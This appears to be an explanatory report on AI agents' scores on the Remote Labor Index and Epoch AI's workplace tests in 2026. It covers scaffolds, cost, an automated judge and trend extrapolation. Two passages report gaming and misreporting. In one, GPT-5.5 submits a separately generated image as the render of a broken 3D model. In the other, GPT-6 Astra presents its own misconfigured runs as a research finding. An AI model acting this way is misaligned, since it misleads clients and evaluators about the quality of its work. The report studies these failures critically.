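Early reports, including The Decoder's, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article on the results, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. That score means 35 successes. The 22 untested projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, and Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed them all. The later score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently completed three of the remaining 22.

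The Center for AI Safety also showed the newer models' work on three projects. The work had improved on each, but a client would still have rejected Fable 5's version of all three. Fable 5 made a much better engagement ring than earlier models had, a project agents had failed in 2025, but its rounded prongs still looked like low-effort work. In a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models' animation was smoother and better matched to the voice-over. For the apartment with the scanned cadastral plan, their floor plans were more accurate and their 3D models more detailed.

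### The November results

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model's RLI score as 41.3%, the highest reported as of early December, along with scores for three other models. The Wilson interval is about 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2 and 17% to 27% for Opus 5.5, so luck in the choice of projects can't explain the difference. The other three models finished within eight projects of one another, so their order means little.

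The product page doesn't identify who ran or judged the tests or give the budget. It refers readers to the model's system card for methods. Each of the four scores corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, which suggests that the tests used the full set. Because 230 of the projects are private, Anthropic would have needed help from the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singled out the RLI score as "a large and important gain" and took it as proof that Fable 5.2 could do work that had been impossible before. He also noted that Opus 5.5 was still ahead on two tests in which a judge compares finished work. On one of them, AA-Briefcase, the models were nearly tied, with Elo scores of 1,800 for Opus 5.5 and 1,785 for Fable 5.2.

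The type of work may explain why Fable 5.2 gained so much more on the RLI. Anthropic describes it as its best model for 3D design, animation and video, all of which are common in the index. A score for each type of project would settle this, but Anthropic's table gives only the total.

Better vision probably helped too, since the RLI researchers had blamed many early failures on agents' inability to check visual work. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same test and completed half as many RLI projects as Fable 5.2, so reading images well is not enough to do well on the RLI.

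### Better models and better conditions

The agents tested in July 2026 also had much better tools than those tested in 2025. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the scaffolds that programmers already used with those models. It added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing, so an agent could use the command line and graphical programs in the same session.

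Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D work, FreeCAD for technical drawing, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. It could work for up to 24 hours, whereas desktop sessions in the first round ended after an hour by default. It could also use an Nvidia A100, a powerful graphics processor, for jobs such as rendering. The models ran at a high reasoning setting, which lets them reason for longer before acting.

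The Center also added a second agent as a critic. After the first agent finished, the critic opened the files, took screenshots and checked the work against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work, and the cycle repeated until the critic approved the work or the run reached its spending limit.

The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more per unit of text. A higher limit alone would have made little difference in 2025, when agents spent an average of just over $2. With the critic, agents could now use the extra money to fix mistakes.

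These limits are high compared with what some of the work is worth. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of its 38 successes, compared with an average human price of $632.60. The real cost was lower, because the Center set the limits so that most attempts would finish without reaching them, but it did not publish the average.

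No published comparison shows how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better conditions. Separating the two would require running an old model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, under the new conditions, or a new model under the old ones. The Center did not report how much the critic improved results, and said it would later study the effect of spending.

The July scores show that the model matters. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same scaffold, applications and time limit. Fable 5 also had a higher spending limit, which complicates the comparison, but the higher limit was meant to offset its higher prices.

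The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 would be stronger evidence if both had worked under the same conditions. Anthropic's product page does not specify the conditions, except that Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort while the other models ran at their highest available setting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced a price a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's. The same budget therefore buys 25% more text, so a price cut alone can let an agent do more work.

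Some of the rise to 15.8% probably came from correcting the weak setup of the first round. That doesn't make the later scores less real, since a client would also want a good setup.

### The pace of the rise

The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over 12 months, a factor of about 16.5. That is slightly more than four doublings, or about one every three months.

This figure is imprecise because the starting score is based on only six successes. The score doubled about every four months if the true rate for Manus was 5.3%, the top of its interval, and about every two and a half months if it was 1.2%, the bottom. The figure also depends on the starting date. Counting from June 2025, when Manus did most of its work, gives a doubling time of a little over four months.

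The rise was also uneven. Between July and the release of Fable 5.2, the best new score was 21.3%, not far above Fable 5's 15.8%. Fable 5.2 then nearly doubled the 21.3% score.

The score can't keep doubling at any pace, because it can't exceed 100%. At the same rate, it would reach about 83% in another three months and 165% three months after that.

A common way to handle such a limit is to track the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

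odds = p / (1 − p).

The odds rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, which is 4.8 doublings, or one every two and a half months. If they kept doubling at that pace, the score would be about 61% after three months, 78% after six and 95% after a year. Each doubling adds fewer points as the score nears 100%, so the score never passes 100% however long the odds keep doubling.

This calculation illustrates the effect of the limit, but it isn't a forecast. The best agent still fails the remaining projects, and some may need abilities that are improving slowly. The practical ceiling may also be below 100%, because an evaluator would sometimes consider even another equally skilled professional's work worse than the original.

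### The automated judge

As agents began to complete more projects, human judging became a larger expense, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to test whether it could replace the human judges. The judge was an agent that opened the AI's work and the human deliverable in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version.

The Center calibrated the judge on Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. It adjusted a single pass mark until the judge accepted about as much of their combined work as human evaluators had, which was 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

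| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge was much better at ranking the models. It put both newer models well above the older ones and Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, as the human evaluators had. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the judge and the humans was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The Center concluded that an AI judge could track relative progress but could not measure how much work AI can do.

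For the apartment project, a designer would normally produce the bathroom views from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a separate, attractive picture and submitted that as the render. A judge who looked only at the picture might accept it, but opening the 3D file would reveal the problem.

The Center's explanation is that checking this work requires the same skills as doing it. A judge that cannot operate 3D software well will miss faults visible only in that software. The calibration probably contributed too. The four older models succeeded in only about 32 of 960 attempts (3.3%), so the Center had few examples of good or nearly good work to use in setting the pass mark. Newer models produce more work that looks convincing at first, and a lenient judge makes the most mistakes on such work.

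If a judge with the same bias produced the November record of 41.3%, human judges would have scored the same work between 14% and 18%. It is more likely that humans judged the work, because human judging is part of how the RLI defines its score. But a clear statement of who judged Fable 5.2's work matters more here than it would for a test with an answer key.

### Project length and success

Another measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a falling curve to a model's success rate against human completion time and finding where the curve crosses 50%. The RLI has human completion times for most of its projects, so the Center for AI Safety tried to apply the method.

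It didn't work because the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took humans longer. The 50% point has no useful meaning unless success rates fall as projects get longer.

The Center explains that, across such varied work, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. The models couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Within a single field such as programming, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, and the Center accepts that time horizons work there.

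Fable 5 had only 38 successes across projects of different lengths, so a gentle decline in success on longer projects could be hard to see. The Center found the pattern before Fable 5.2 more than doubled the number of successes, and it said the pattern might change as models improve.

A much larger study also found that task length matters less than you might expect. Nine researchers at MIT's FutureTech lab collected more than 60,000 expert ratings of AI work on text-based tasks. According to MIT Sloan, making tasks ten times longer reduced the success rate by only six or seven percentage points. The tasks were much simpler than most RLI projects, and AI did a minimally acceptable job on roughly 50% to 75% of them.

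A growing time horizon in software can't be converted into an RLI score, because an agent that can program for a whole day may still fail a one-hour music job.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from the work of its own staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and the planning of experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

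Epoch scored the AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

The same two models completed 17.9% and 20.8% of the RLI projects. The 65% is much higher only because Epoch gave credit for parts of a task. Failing all 11 of Epoch's tasks is also compatible with the RLI scores, because an agent with an 18% chance of success on each task would fail all 11 about one time in nine.

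Some of the mistakes would be hard for a client to notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment.

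Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the standard therefore applies only to the remaining tasks, just as the RLI's results don't cover most writing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, although the two named in the title led Epoch's index of general AI capability.

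Bad luck is less likely to explain Fable 5.2's result. An agent with a 41% chance of succeeding at each task would fail 11 in a row only about three times in a thousand. If the November test was of similar size and the model failed every task, Epoch's tasks must be harder for it than a typical RLI project, or Epoch's standard must be stricter. Both are plausible, since Epoch's tasks require the agent to decide which experiment to run and what the results mean, while an RLI brief specifies what to make.
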